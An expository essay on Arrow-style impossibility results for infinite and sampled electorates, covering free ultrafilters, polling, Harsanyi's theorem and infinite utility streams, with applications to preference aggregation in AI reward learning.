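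The theorem doesn't give a useful figure for any particular rule. Mossel's δ is exp(−C/ε²¹) for some constant C, so if ε is 0.1, the exponent is −C times 10²¹. Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved this to a constant times (ε/k²)³ for k alternatives and showed that the dependence on ε is close to the best possible, but concedes that the constant is extremely small. The theorem does establish that adding voters can't make the problem disappear. A free ultrafilter avoids cycles although no single voter has any influence, but a large finite electorate can come close to that only if it practically fixes part of the ranking in advance.

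### Voters who influence one another

People don't choose their opinions at random, so some rankings may be more common than others. Mossel's theorem also covers this case, provided that each ranking is possible and as common as its reverse. Koehler and Mossel report a later extension to any distribution in which every ranking is possible. These versions still assume that voters form their rankings independently.

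Koehler and Mossel drop that assumption, using a model from physics in which voters tend to agree. The probability of a profile is proportional to exp(−βD/n), where D adds up, over all ordered pairs of voters, the number of pairs of alternatives that the two voters rank in opposite orders. If β is 0, voters are independent, and a larger β makes disagreement less likely. For a very large electorate with three alternatives, their formula gives the following chances of a majority cycle:

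| Strength of agreement, β | Chance of a majority cycle |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.9% |
| Above 0.75 | 0% |

Below 0.75, a version of Mossel's theorem still holds for every rule that satisfies independence. Above it, the chance of a majority cycle shrinks exponentially as the number of voters grows. Koehler and Mossel also study a society in which each voter is influenced by only one partner, and find that the theorem holds there however strong the influence is.

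A large finite electorate can therefore avoid Arrow's problem in practice with ordinary majority voting, if opinions are correlated strongly enough across the whole society. Adding voters helps only if that correlation exists. Majority voting is also more attractive than a free ultrafilter, because the group's ranking reflects what most people think.

### When no ballot tips the result

In a finite electorate, some voter must be pivotal, meaning that their ballot can change the result. If everyone prefers x to y, then by unanimity the group does too. If the voters then switch to y one at a time, the group prefers y by the end, so one of the switches must have changed the group's preference. Mossel's argument extends Barberà's proof of Arrow's theorem, which uses such pivotal voters.

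Suppose voters 0, 1, 2 and so on switch one at a time from preferring x to preferring y. If a free ultrafilter determines the group's preference, no single switch changes it, and neither would losing a million ballots. Yet once everyone has switched, the group prefers y.

If each voter tosses a fair coin to choose between x and y, the event that the group prefers x also has no probability under such a rule. By symmetry, the probability would have to be one half. But changing finitely many votes never changes the result, so by Kolmogorov's zero-one law the probability would have to be 0 or 1. We therefore can't say how often the rule favours x, and Mossel's theorem has no direct counterpart for it.

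Other intuitions from the finite case still hold with infinitely many voters. Kirman and Sondermann's theorem and the partition lemma hold because their proofs treat each of finitely many groups as one voter. Arguments can fail if they rely on counting voters, going through them one at a time or giving each of them some weight.

### Polling an infinite electorate

AI developers can't ask everyone, so, as Halpern and colleagues point out, a reward model must generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population, as well as to new prompts and responses. Under a free ultrafilter, generalising from sampled voters to the whole population is impossible without further assumptions about the voters.

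Suppose we ask finitely many voters whether they prefer x or y. The remaining voters form a decisive coalition, because they include all but finitely many of the electorate, so if they all prefer the same option, the group prefers it too. The answers we have are consistent with the remaining voters all preferring x or all preferring y, so they can't determine how the group ranks the two. This holds for any finite number of voters, even if we use earlier answers to choose whom to ask next.

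We can't draw a fair random sample from an infinite list of voters numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. The voters' chances of being drawn must add up to 1, but they would add up to more than 1 if each voter had the same positive chance, and to 0 if each had no chance. Any method of drawing voters must therefore favour some of them.

A continuous population does allow fair sampling, but it hardly helps. Suppose a coalition with one millionth of the population is decisive. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 people includes at least one of its members is

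1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%

For a 95 per cent chance of including a member of the coalition, we would need a sample of about three million people, and we would probably still miss the smaller decisive coalitions. Even if the sample included a member, we wouldn't know which person it was, and the other members might disagree with them.

The same sample gives a good estimate of population shares. If we ask 10,000 people to choose between x and y, the result will be within about one percentage point of the true share 95 per cent of the time, whether the population is a large country or a continuum. If all 10,000 prefer x, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99.97 per cent of the population does. That would be enough to decide between x and y under a rule based on shares. Under a free ultrafilter, the group could still prefer y, because the remaining 0.03 per cent might include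 a decisive coalition.

The results of share-based rules can also be hard to predict when a contest is close. *Sample Complexity for Winner Prediction in Elections* (2015) analyses how many votes a pollster must sample, and measures closeness by the margin of victory, the smallest number of votes that would have to change to produce a different winner. If 51 per cent of a large population prefers x, a sample of 10,000 identifies the majority about 98 per cent of the time. If only 50.1 per cent does, the figure falls to about 58 per cent, though a large enough sample would restore the accuracy.

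A dictatorship is hard to poll too, if we don't know who the dictator is. A random sample of 10,000 people from a world of eight billion has one chance in 800,000 of including the dictator. *Gaussian Bounds for Noise Correlation of Functions* shows more generally that, with many voters and a small sample, the outcome of a majority vote is easier to predict than a dictator's choice. If everyone votes at random and each voter has a 1 per cent chance of being sampled, the best prediction is right about 53.2 per cent of the time for a majority vote and 50.5 per cent for a dictatorship. Unlike a free ultrafilter, though, a dictatorship has one voter whose answer is all a pollster needs, if the pollster can find that voter.

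### A theory of social choice built on samples

In *Representative Social Choice*, Qiu (2024) assumes that nobody can consult the whole population. Both the population and the list of issues on which it has opinions may be infinite. A mechanism receives only a finite number of records, each giving a randomly drawn person's ranking of the outcomes on a randomly drawn issue. It must then choose a collective position on every issue from a set of permitted candidates. In AI training, the records are annotators' comparisons, and the candidates are the ways the language model could behave.

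For yes-or-no issues, Qiu judges a candidate by how often it agrees with a random person on a random issue. Estimating this for one candidate is like running an ordinary poll. But if a mechanism picks the candidate that fits the sample best, and there are many candidates, the winner may fit well only by luck. The risk depends on how flexible the set of candidates is. Qiu measures flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension V, the size of the largest set of issues on which the candidates can give every possible combination of answers. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's agreement with the sample is within ε of its agreement with the population, as long as the number of records is at least

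(c/ε²) · V · (log V + log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

for some constant c. The candidate that fits the sample best is then within 2ε of the best one available. The size of the population doesn't appear in the formula. Doubling the flexibility of the model, however, requires somewhat more than twice as many records.

This good news doesn't remove Arrow's problem. Suppose each issue has at least three outcomes and every combination of rankings is permitted. Qiu proves that no mechanism can meet the following conditions for every population, with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows:

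- It respects unanimous preferences.
- It reaches the same verdict on two outcomes in any two populations where the same share prefers the first to the second.
- It settles on a verdict about two outcomes whenever the population isn't evenly split between them.

To prove this, Qiu divides the population into an odd number of equal groups whose members agree. No pair of outcomes can then be tied, so with a large enough sample the mechanism produces a definite ranking. It then works like a rule for finitely many voters, so by Arrow's theorem one of the groups must be a dictator. But the records don't show which group a person belongs to, so the mechanism can't favour one group over another of the same size. This proof adapts to samples the argument that no rule based on population shares is Arrow-consistent, and like that argument it holds for infinite populations.

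Qiu's second theorem allows for limits on what the mechanism may choose. In one example, a jury ranks acquittal, community service and imprisonment for two burglars, one of whom stole $5,000 and the other $50,000, and it won't punish the first more harshly than the second. For the first burglar, a swap that moves a milder outcome above a harsher one never violates this limit, but the reverse swap can. Qiu shows that the impossibility remains if the swaps that are always allowed on some issue form a cycle of three or more outcomes. If those swaps only run in one direction, as they do for the first burglar, some sets of candidates permit a mechanism that meets all the conditions. Qiu suggests that a language model's existing tendencies could impose similar limits. If so, the mechanism would avoid the impossibility because the model couldn't learn to give certain answers, and someone would still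 have to ask whether those limits were fair.

### One question or two

In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) study how little each person needs to tell a developer. They assume that a person's utility for a response is a weighted sum of its d features. They represent each person by a list of these d weights, scaled so that their squares add up to 1, and the population by an unknown distribution over such lists. There may be infinitely many possible people and responses.

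One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The developer shows each person two responses whose features differ in a random direction, and records that direction if the person prefers the first response and zero otherwise. For any one person, the average record over all directions points towards that person's weights, because the components perpendicular to them cancel out. Averaging over many people and multiplying by a known factor gives the average person's weights, which can be applied to any response to get its average utility. To estimate the average weights to within ε with probability 1 − δ, the developer needs at most a constant times (d/ε²) · log(1/δ) people. As in Qiu's result, the size of the population doesn't matter. A coalition with one millionth of the population can move the average by at most two millionths, so missing it barely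 affects the estimate.

However, a developer who collects one comparison per person can't learn how unequal the results are. Suppose half the population has one list of weights and the other half has the opposite. Every comparison then splits 50 to 50, whatever the list is. A response that half the people love and half hate has the same average utility as one that leaves everybody indifferent, and the developer can't use the comparisons to distinguish the two, even with infinitely many people.

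Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person are enough to determine the whole distribution of weights, because they show which opinions go together. Estimating the average and the variance this way takes a number of people roughly proportional to d. Finer details can require many more people. With ten features, the bound for the fourth moment, which is sensitive to small groups with extreme views, includes a factor of 11¹⁴, or about 380 trillion. Ge and colleagues observe that developers, who usually don't record which annotator gave which answer, may therefore learn only one bit about each person. Linking two answers from the same person would be a small change, and it would show developers which opinions go together, which they can't learn by adding annotators who each give one answer.

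These results assume that preferences are weighted sums and that the developer can find a pair of responses that differ in any chosen direction. If preferences can take any form, a population can disagree in far more ways, and asking each person two questions wouldn't be enough to describe it.

### More data and larger models

*Impossibility of Collective Intelligence* (Muandet, 2022) applies Arrow's reasoning to machine learning systems trained on data from several environments, such as different hospitals, demographic groups or individual users. The environments are the voters, and the possible models are the alternatives. Each environment's ranking of the models is based on how many errors they make on its data, or on some other measure of risk. Muandet requires a learning algorithm to satisfy versions of unanimity and independence. Changing the scale used to measure risk in any one environment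 must not change the result, and the algorithm's choices from larger and smaller sets of models must be consistent. With three or more environments, the only algorithms that meet these conditions follow the ranking of a single environment, the dictator.

Muandet notes that the result holds even if the set of possible models is infinite, and concludes that neither more data nor larger models will be enough to avoid it. In this argument, the models are the alternatives and the environments are the voters. The proof needs the number of environments to be finite, because it shows that any decisive set of two or more environments contains a smaller decisive set, and repeats this step until only one environment is left. With infinitely many environments, the process may never reach a single one. If the algorithm only has to choose from finite sets of models, a rule based on a free ultrafilter then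 satisfies all of Muandet's conditions without a dictator. This follows from the construction behind Fishburn's theorem and isn't part of Muandet's paper.

The practical conclusion is still right, but the reason depends on what "more data" means. More patients from the same hospitals improve the estimates of how each hospital ranks the models, but add no voters. More hospitals add voters, as do more training examples in a version of the problem where Muandet counts each example as a voter, but the number of voters stays finite. Larger models only add alternatives, and Arrow's theorem already holds with three of them.

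Muandet therefore considers relaxing the conditions. One could let an algorithm choose inconsistently, limit the situations it has to handle, or give up unanimity or independence, but each option has drawbacks. Muandet pays most attention to the condition about scales, which prevents an algorithm from comparing the size of an improvement in one environment with its size in another. Suppose a new diagnostic system reduces errors by the same amount at a hospital in Baltimore and at one in Thailand. If we can say that both hospitals have gained equally, the algorithm can use more than each hospital's ranking of the models, and the impossibility no longer follows. Muandet doubts that we often know enough to say so, because differences in culture, privacy rules and how people measure outcomes can make equal numbers mean different things.

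## Does measuring strength of preference solve the infinite case?

Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so a slight preference counts the same as a strong one. A rule that is allowed to compare the sizes of different people's gains and losses can avoid a dictator even in a finite group. With infinitely many people, though, the gains and losses may have no well-defined total, and one way to define one is with a free ultrafilter.

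### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups that choose between gambles as well as sure outcomes. Gambles let us measure strength of preference. We set a person's utility at 1 for their best option and 0 for their worst. If they are indifferent between a third option and a gamble with a 40 per cent chance of the best and a 60 per cent chance of the worst, the third option has a utility of 0.4.

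McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, describe a version of the theorem with these conditions:

- Each person's preferences over gambles are complete, transitive and continuous, and so are the group's. Continuity here means roughly that nothing is infinitely better than anything else.
- Everyone, including the group, satisfies strong independence: x is at least as good as y exactly when a gamble between x and z is at least as good as the same gamble with y in place of x.
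- If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, so is the group. If everyone finds x at least as good as y, so does the group, and if someone also strictly prefers x, the group does too.

The theorem implies that the group must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of individual utilities, with a positive weight for each person. If each person gets the same expected utility from two gambles, everyone is indifferent between them, so the group is too. The group's utility therefore depends only on the list of individual utilities. Tossing a coin to choose between two gambles averages each person's utility and also the group's. This is possible only if the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

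Suppose voter 1 ranks three options ABC and voter 2 ranks them CBA:

| Option | Voter 1's utility | Voter 2's utility | Total, equal weights | Total, voter 1 weighted triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the compromise B comes first, which no Arrow-consistent rule allows for these two rankings. If both voters valued B at only 0.2, B would come last even though neither ranking had changed, so Harsanyi's sum violates Arrow's independence condition. Harsanyi's theorem also covers only one set of individual preferences at a time, while Arrow's conditions relate the group's rankings across different sets.

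The last column shows what the theorem doesn't determine. Tripling all of voter 1's utilities describes the same preferences equally well, because choices between gambles don't fix the unit of utility. As McCarthy and colleagues point out, one can absorb the weights into the utilities, and Harsanyi introduced comparisons between people only after proving the main result.

### The dispute over coherent extrapolated volition

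The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should pursue what people would want on reflection, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). An anonymous post on the forum LessWrong, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), argued that Arrow's theorem might be one of the strongest objections to this proposal. The post rejected the reply that human preferences have strengths, citing a 1977 theorem by Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler that extends Arrow's result to utilities. In the comments, Qiaochu Yuan replied that Harsanyi's theorem "seems more relevant than Arrow".

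Kalai and Schmeidler assume that we know each person's utilities only up to the choice of a zero and a unit. To add such utilities, we first have to put them on a common scale, for example by giving everyone's best option 1 and their worst 0. Yuan explained that this breaks one of the theorem's conditions, which says that leaving out some options must not change the verdict on the rest. Here is an example with three voters:

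| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 2, each | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 2 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

The group chooses y. If z is no longer available, y becomes the worst option for voters 1 and 2, so its utility for them drops from 0.9 to 0. The totals are then 2 for x and 1 for y, so the group chooses x.

The theorem also requires continuity. The post took this to be the axiom about individual preferences that Harsanyi uses, and concluded that an AI might avoid the theorem by modelling people without that axiom. Another commenter, Nisan, described continuity as a condition on the method of aggregation, whose result must not change abruptly when preferences change slightly. Dropping the axiom about individuals would therefore not remove the theorem's condition. Yuan and Nisan also doubted that Kalai and Schmeidler had chosen the right definition of a slight change,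 since theirs puts a completely indifferent person far from everybody else.

Yuan noted that the problem disappears if people have actual utilities that we can compare on a common scale. But a "utility monster", someone with enormous utilities, could then outweigh everyone else. Another commenter, gwern, added that people would have an incentive to become utility monsters, just as they do to stuff ballot boxes. Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everybody has the same amount of money to spend on outcomes, which is one way to set the scale.

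Yuan was right that Harsanyi's theorem describes the more promising approach, but the post found a real difficulty. Harsanyi's theorem gives the form of the group's utility but doesn't determine the weights, and Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem shows how hard it is to derive them from preferences alone. Even for a group of two, someone designing such an AI would have to decide how one person's gain compares with the other's.

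### Weights for infinitely many people

Suppose we have settled how to compare different people's utilities, and everyone's utility lies between 0 and 1. If the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on and all have the same positive weight, an option that gives everyone 1 and an option that gives everyone 0.5 both have infinite totals. Ordinary arithmetic with infinity has only one positive infinite value, so the two options tie, although everyone prefers the first.

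We could give people unequal weights that add up to 1, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum is then always finite and everyone's gains count. However, whatever weights we choose, some finite group has more than 99.9 per cent of the total. When the voters are generations, economists call this discounting. Lauwers (2014), in *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams*, illustrates how much the discount rate matters. A dollar invested today must return about $16 in 200 years to be worthwhile at a rate of 1.4 per cent, but about $206 at 2.7 per cent.

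Lauwers also gives an example in which generations share a forest. If every generation cuts sparingly, each has a utility of 0.25 for ever. If instead n generations hold back further, they get 0.1 each, and the next n can cut at full capacity and get 1 each. The forest is then gone, and every later generation gets 0. Suppose each generation has 1 per cent less weight than the one before. Sparing use then scores 0.25, but destroying the forest scores about 0.30 at the best n, which is 79. With a discount of 0.1 per cent, destroying the forest still scores higher, and the best n rises to about 800. Discounting gives almost no weight to the generations after some date, who are nearly everyone, whereas a free ultrafilter gives no weight to the generations before any given date.

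Reward learning assumes an average over a probability distribution. Halpern and colleagues model annotators as drawn at random, so a person's weight is their chance of being drawn. In a continuum everyone can have an equal chance, and the average is finite as long as utilities have a fixed range. A tiny coalition can then barely move it, so there is no invisible dictator. Without a fixed range the average may be infinite. For example, if half the population has a utility of 2, a quarter has 4, an eighth has 8 and so on, each of the infinitely many groups adds 1 to the average.

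This option doesn't help with an infinite list of people, because they can't all have the same chance of being drawn. It also requires knowing how strong people's preferences are, but annotators usually report only which response they prefer. Relying on those reports alone can lower average welfare considerably.

### An average that never settles

To treat the people on an endless list equally, we could average over the first n of them and see what happens as n grows. If half the people have a utility of 1 and half have 0, alternating along the list, the average settles at 1/2. But some averages never settle. Divide the list into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on people, and give the blocks utilities of 1 and 0 alternately:

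| Size of latest block | Utility in that block | People so far | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.333 |
| 4 | 1 | 7 | 0.714 |
| 8 | 0 | 15 | 0.333 |
| 16 | 1 | 31 | 0.677 |
| 32 | 0 | 63 | 0.333 |

Each block is slightly larger than all the earlier ones combined, so the average keeps swinging between 1/3 and about 2/3. If the alternative gives everyone 0.5, the better choice depends on where we stop counting.

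A free ultrafilter can pick a limit, this time using sets of stopping points instead of coalitions of voters. The limit is the number for which, however strictly we define "close", the average stays close to it on some set of stopping points in the ultrafilter. If the ultrafilter contains the set {1, 7, 31, 127, ...}, the limit is 2/3. If it contains {3, 15, 63, ...}, the limit is 1/3. Other ultrafilters give every value in between. The choice of ultrafilter therefore determines whether the group prefers the blocks to 0.5 for everyone, and we have no more reason to choose one ultrafilter over another here than we had in Arrow's problem.

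The arbitrariness does less harm here, however, because every free ultrafilter gives the same limit when the average converges. If every hundredth person loses 1 and everyone else gains 1, the average rises, whereas a rule based on a free ultrafilter on voters might choose what the one per cent prefer. Swapping neighbours reverses an ultrafilter's result when the evens disagree with the odds, but it doesn't change the long-run average.

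The average depends on the order of the list. If the even-numbered people have a utility of 1 and the odd-numbered people have 0, the average in numerical order is 1/2. If we instead repeatedly list two even-numbered people and then one odd-numbered person, the average is 2/3, although the same people have the same utilities. Time provides an order for generations, but Goodman and Lederman (2024) point out in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance* that a single generation might contain infinitely many people, who have no natural order.

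### Infinite totals

An average also misses any gain to finitely many people. Making a million people better off doesn't change the average of an infinite population. In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord (2025) counts such gains by using the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary numbers with infinitely large and infinitely small ones.

A hyperreal number can be represented by an infinite sequence of real numbers. Two sequences represent the same hyperreal number if the set of positions where they agree belongs to a chosen free ultrafilter. Ord defines an infinite sum as the hyperreal number represented by its running totals. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + ... are 1, 2, 3 and so on, which represent the number Ord calls ω. The sum 2 + 2 + 2 + ... is 2ω, so giving everyone 2 is better than giving everyone 1. If one person in the first sum drops from 1 to 0, every running total from that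 person onwards is one lower, so the sum is ω − 1.

These results are the same for every free ultrafilter, but others depend on which one is chosen. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, .... If the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions, the sum is ω/2 + 1/2, which is infinitely good. If it contains the set of even positions, the sum is −ω/2, which is infinitely bad. The comparison between the oscillating blocks and 0.5 for everyone also depends on the ultrafilter, because at the ends of the blocks their running total is alternately about n/6 above and n/6 below that of 0.5 for everyone, where n is the number of people so far.

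Ord considers three responses. The most cautious is to leave such sums undefined, and the boldest is to adopt a particular ultrafilter, though Ord concedes that nobody can fully specify one. Ord prefers the third, which is to accept only what is true for every free ultrafilter and treat the rest as indeterminate. Much is still determinate under this approach. For example, adding 7 to one term of an indeterminate sum increases the sum by exactly 7 under every free ultrafilter.

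Measuring strength of preference makes a difference when a decision affects only some of an infinite population. Under an ultrafilter rule for rankings, all our options tie because the people we can't affect are indifferent between them. With hyperreal totals, those people contribute the same amount to every option, so their contribution cancels out when we compare options. If our options affect finitely many people, we only need to compare the sums of their gains and losses.

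### Harsanyi's conditions without an ordinary sum

McCarthy and colleagues extend Harsanyi's theorem to infinite populations without requiring preferences to be complete or continuous. They keep strong independence and the conditions about unanimity. They also assume that if one person can't compare x with y, the others' approval of x isn't enough for the group to rank x at least as high as y. The group's utility then comes from the individual utilities by a rule that works like addition for any finite group. If we split the population in two, the values of the two parts add up to the value of the whole. But over infinitely many people the rule isn't literally a sum, and the conditions don't determine what it is. An ordinary sum is enough if only finitely many people have any chance of existing in each gamble.

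One of their examples gives everyone the same infinitely small weight, and the weights add up to 1. This treats people equally, but it violates continuity because a guaranteed gain for one person is worth less than any chance of the same gain for everybody, even one in a billion.

The conditions also permit an invisible dictator, as an example that is not in the paper but follows from the same reasoning shows. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1. The group values each option at the limit of the individual utilities along a free ultrafilter on the voters, and it breaks ties with a discounted sum of those utilities. This rule meets all the conditions, and everyone's gains count, at least as a tie-breaker. But if the set of even-numbered voters is in the ultrafilter, the group will give each of them an extra 0.1 even if every odd-numbered voter loses 0.9 as a result.

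Measuring strength of preference is therefore not enough to spread power in an infinite population. Requiring that swapping any two people makes no difference is not enough either, because such a swap never changes the limit, and a hyperreal total could break the ties fairly. We also need a stronger form of equal treatment, such as indifference to the exchange between neighbours, which long-run averages satisfy when they converge.

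### A complete ordering that nobody can write down

A weaker goal is to rank all infinite lists of utilities without assigning each one a number. Two modest requirements are that swapping utilities among finitely many people doesn't change a list's rank, and that a list ranks higher if someone gains and no one loses. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete and transitive ranking can meet both, but his proof uses the axiom of choice.

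Zame's *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?* (2007) showed that something of the kind is unavoidable, even if an option only has to count as better when everyone gains. Suppose we draw everyone's utility in two options at random. Under any such ranking, the event that the second option is at least as good as the first can't be assigned a probability. If it could, almost all pairs would be tied, because swapping finitely many people never matters and neither option is favoured. Some fixed option would then tie with almost all others. Zame raises everyone's utility slightly in more than half of all options, choosing the increases so that the improved options also make up more than half of the total. Almost all the originals tie with the fixed option, so their improved versions must beat it. This is a contradiction, because the fixed option would then lose to more than half of all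 options while tying with almost all of them.

It follows that the usual axioms with only dependent choice aren't enough to prove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a ranking and prove that it meets the requirements. In a correction under the same title as Zame's paper, Greinecker and Nielsen prove that there is a ranking with almost no ties. This contradicts Zame's statement that these rankings leave almost all pairs tied or incomparable, but it doesn't affect the paper's main results.

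Lauwers (2009), in *Ordering infinite utility streams comes at the cost of a non-Ramsey set*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. The proof considers lists in which every utility is 0 or 1, and requires only that an option count as better if infinitely many people gain and nobody loses. Lauwers cuts the list of people into blocks, like those in the oscillating average, and compares an option that benefits the odd-numbered blocks with one that benefits the even-numbered blocks. A complete ranking must give a verdict for every way of making infinitely many cuts. If the even blocks win, removing the first cut turns the old even blocks into odd ones, so the even blocks no longer win. If the even blocks don't win, removing suitable cuts merges enough blocks to make them win. So as long as infinitely many cuts remain, we can change the verdict by removing more. Again, dependent choice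 is not enough to prove that such a system of verdicts exists.

A free ultrafilter is enough to produce a ranking of this kind. Lauwers compares two options' running totals at each stopping point, and ranks the first option at least as high as the second when the points where its total is at least as large form a set in the ultrafilter. But Fatalini and Serafin's comparison shows that some equitable rankings need less than a free ultrafilter, so measuring strength of preference reduces the dependence on the axiom of choice without removing it.

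### What giving up completeness buys

Lauwers's survey concludes that an explicitly defined ranking can have at most two of completeness, equal treatment and respect for gains. Giving up completeness allows the other two, and even a stronger form of equal treatment. Goodman and Lederman require that relabelling the people in both options at once, in any way, leaves the comparison unchanged. They also require that an option is better if someone gains and nobody loses.

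No complete ranking meets these two requirements, with or without the axiom of choice. Suppose one option benefits an infinite group A, and another benefits a separate infinite group B by the same amount. Swapping the members of A with those of B reverses the comparison, so neither option can be better. If the options were tied, removing the benefit from one member of A would make the first option worse than the second. But the smaller group is still infinite, so we can swap it with B in the same way, and again neither option can be better. The two original options must therefore be incomparable.

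For options in which people's utilities take only finitely many values, Goodman and Lederman find the ranking that makes the most comparisons. It must also satisfy a condition like strong independence, which says that if x is at least as good as y, blending each person's utilities in both with those in a third option doesn't change that. The ranking adds up the differences between two options, person by person, and gives a verdict only if the result is the same in every order. In practice there are three cases:

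| Who is affected | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Finitely many people | Compare the sums of their gains and losses |
| Infinitely many gain and finitely many lose | The change is an improvement |
| Infinitely many gain and infinitely many lose | No verdict |

This ranking is explicit and has no dictator, visible or invisible. But if 99 per cent of an infinite population gains from a change and one per cent loses the same amount, it does not rank the two outcomes, because relabelling people can turn the 99 per cent into the one per cent.

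Where time or something else gives people a natural order, we can settle more cases by relaxing equal treatment. The overtaking criterion, which Zame and Lauwers both describe, ranks one option above another if its running total eventually stays ahead by more than some fixed amount. It favours the 99 per cent if the one per cent are evenly spread along the list. It still can't compare the oscillating blocks with 0.5 for everyone. If an AI system using this criterion had to choose between such options, it would need some further reason.
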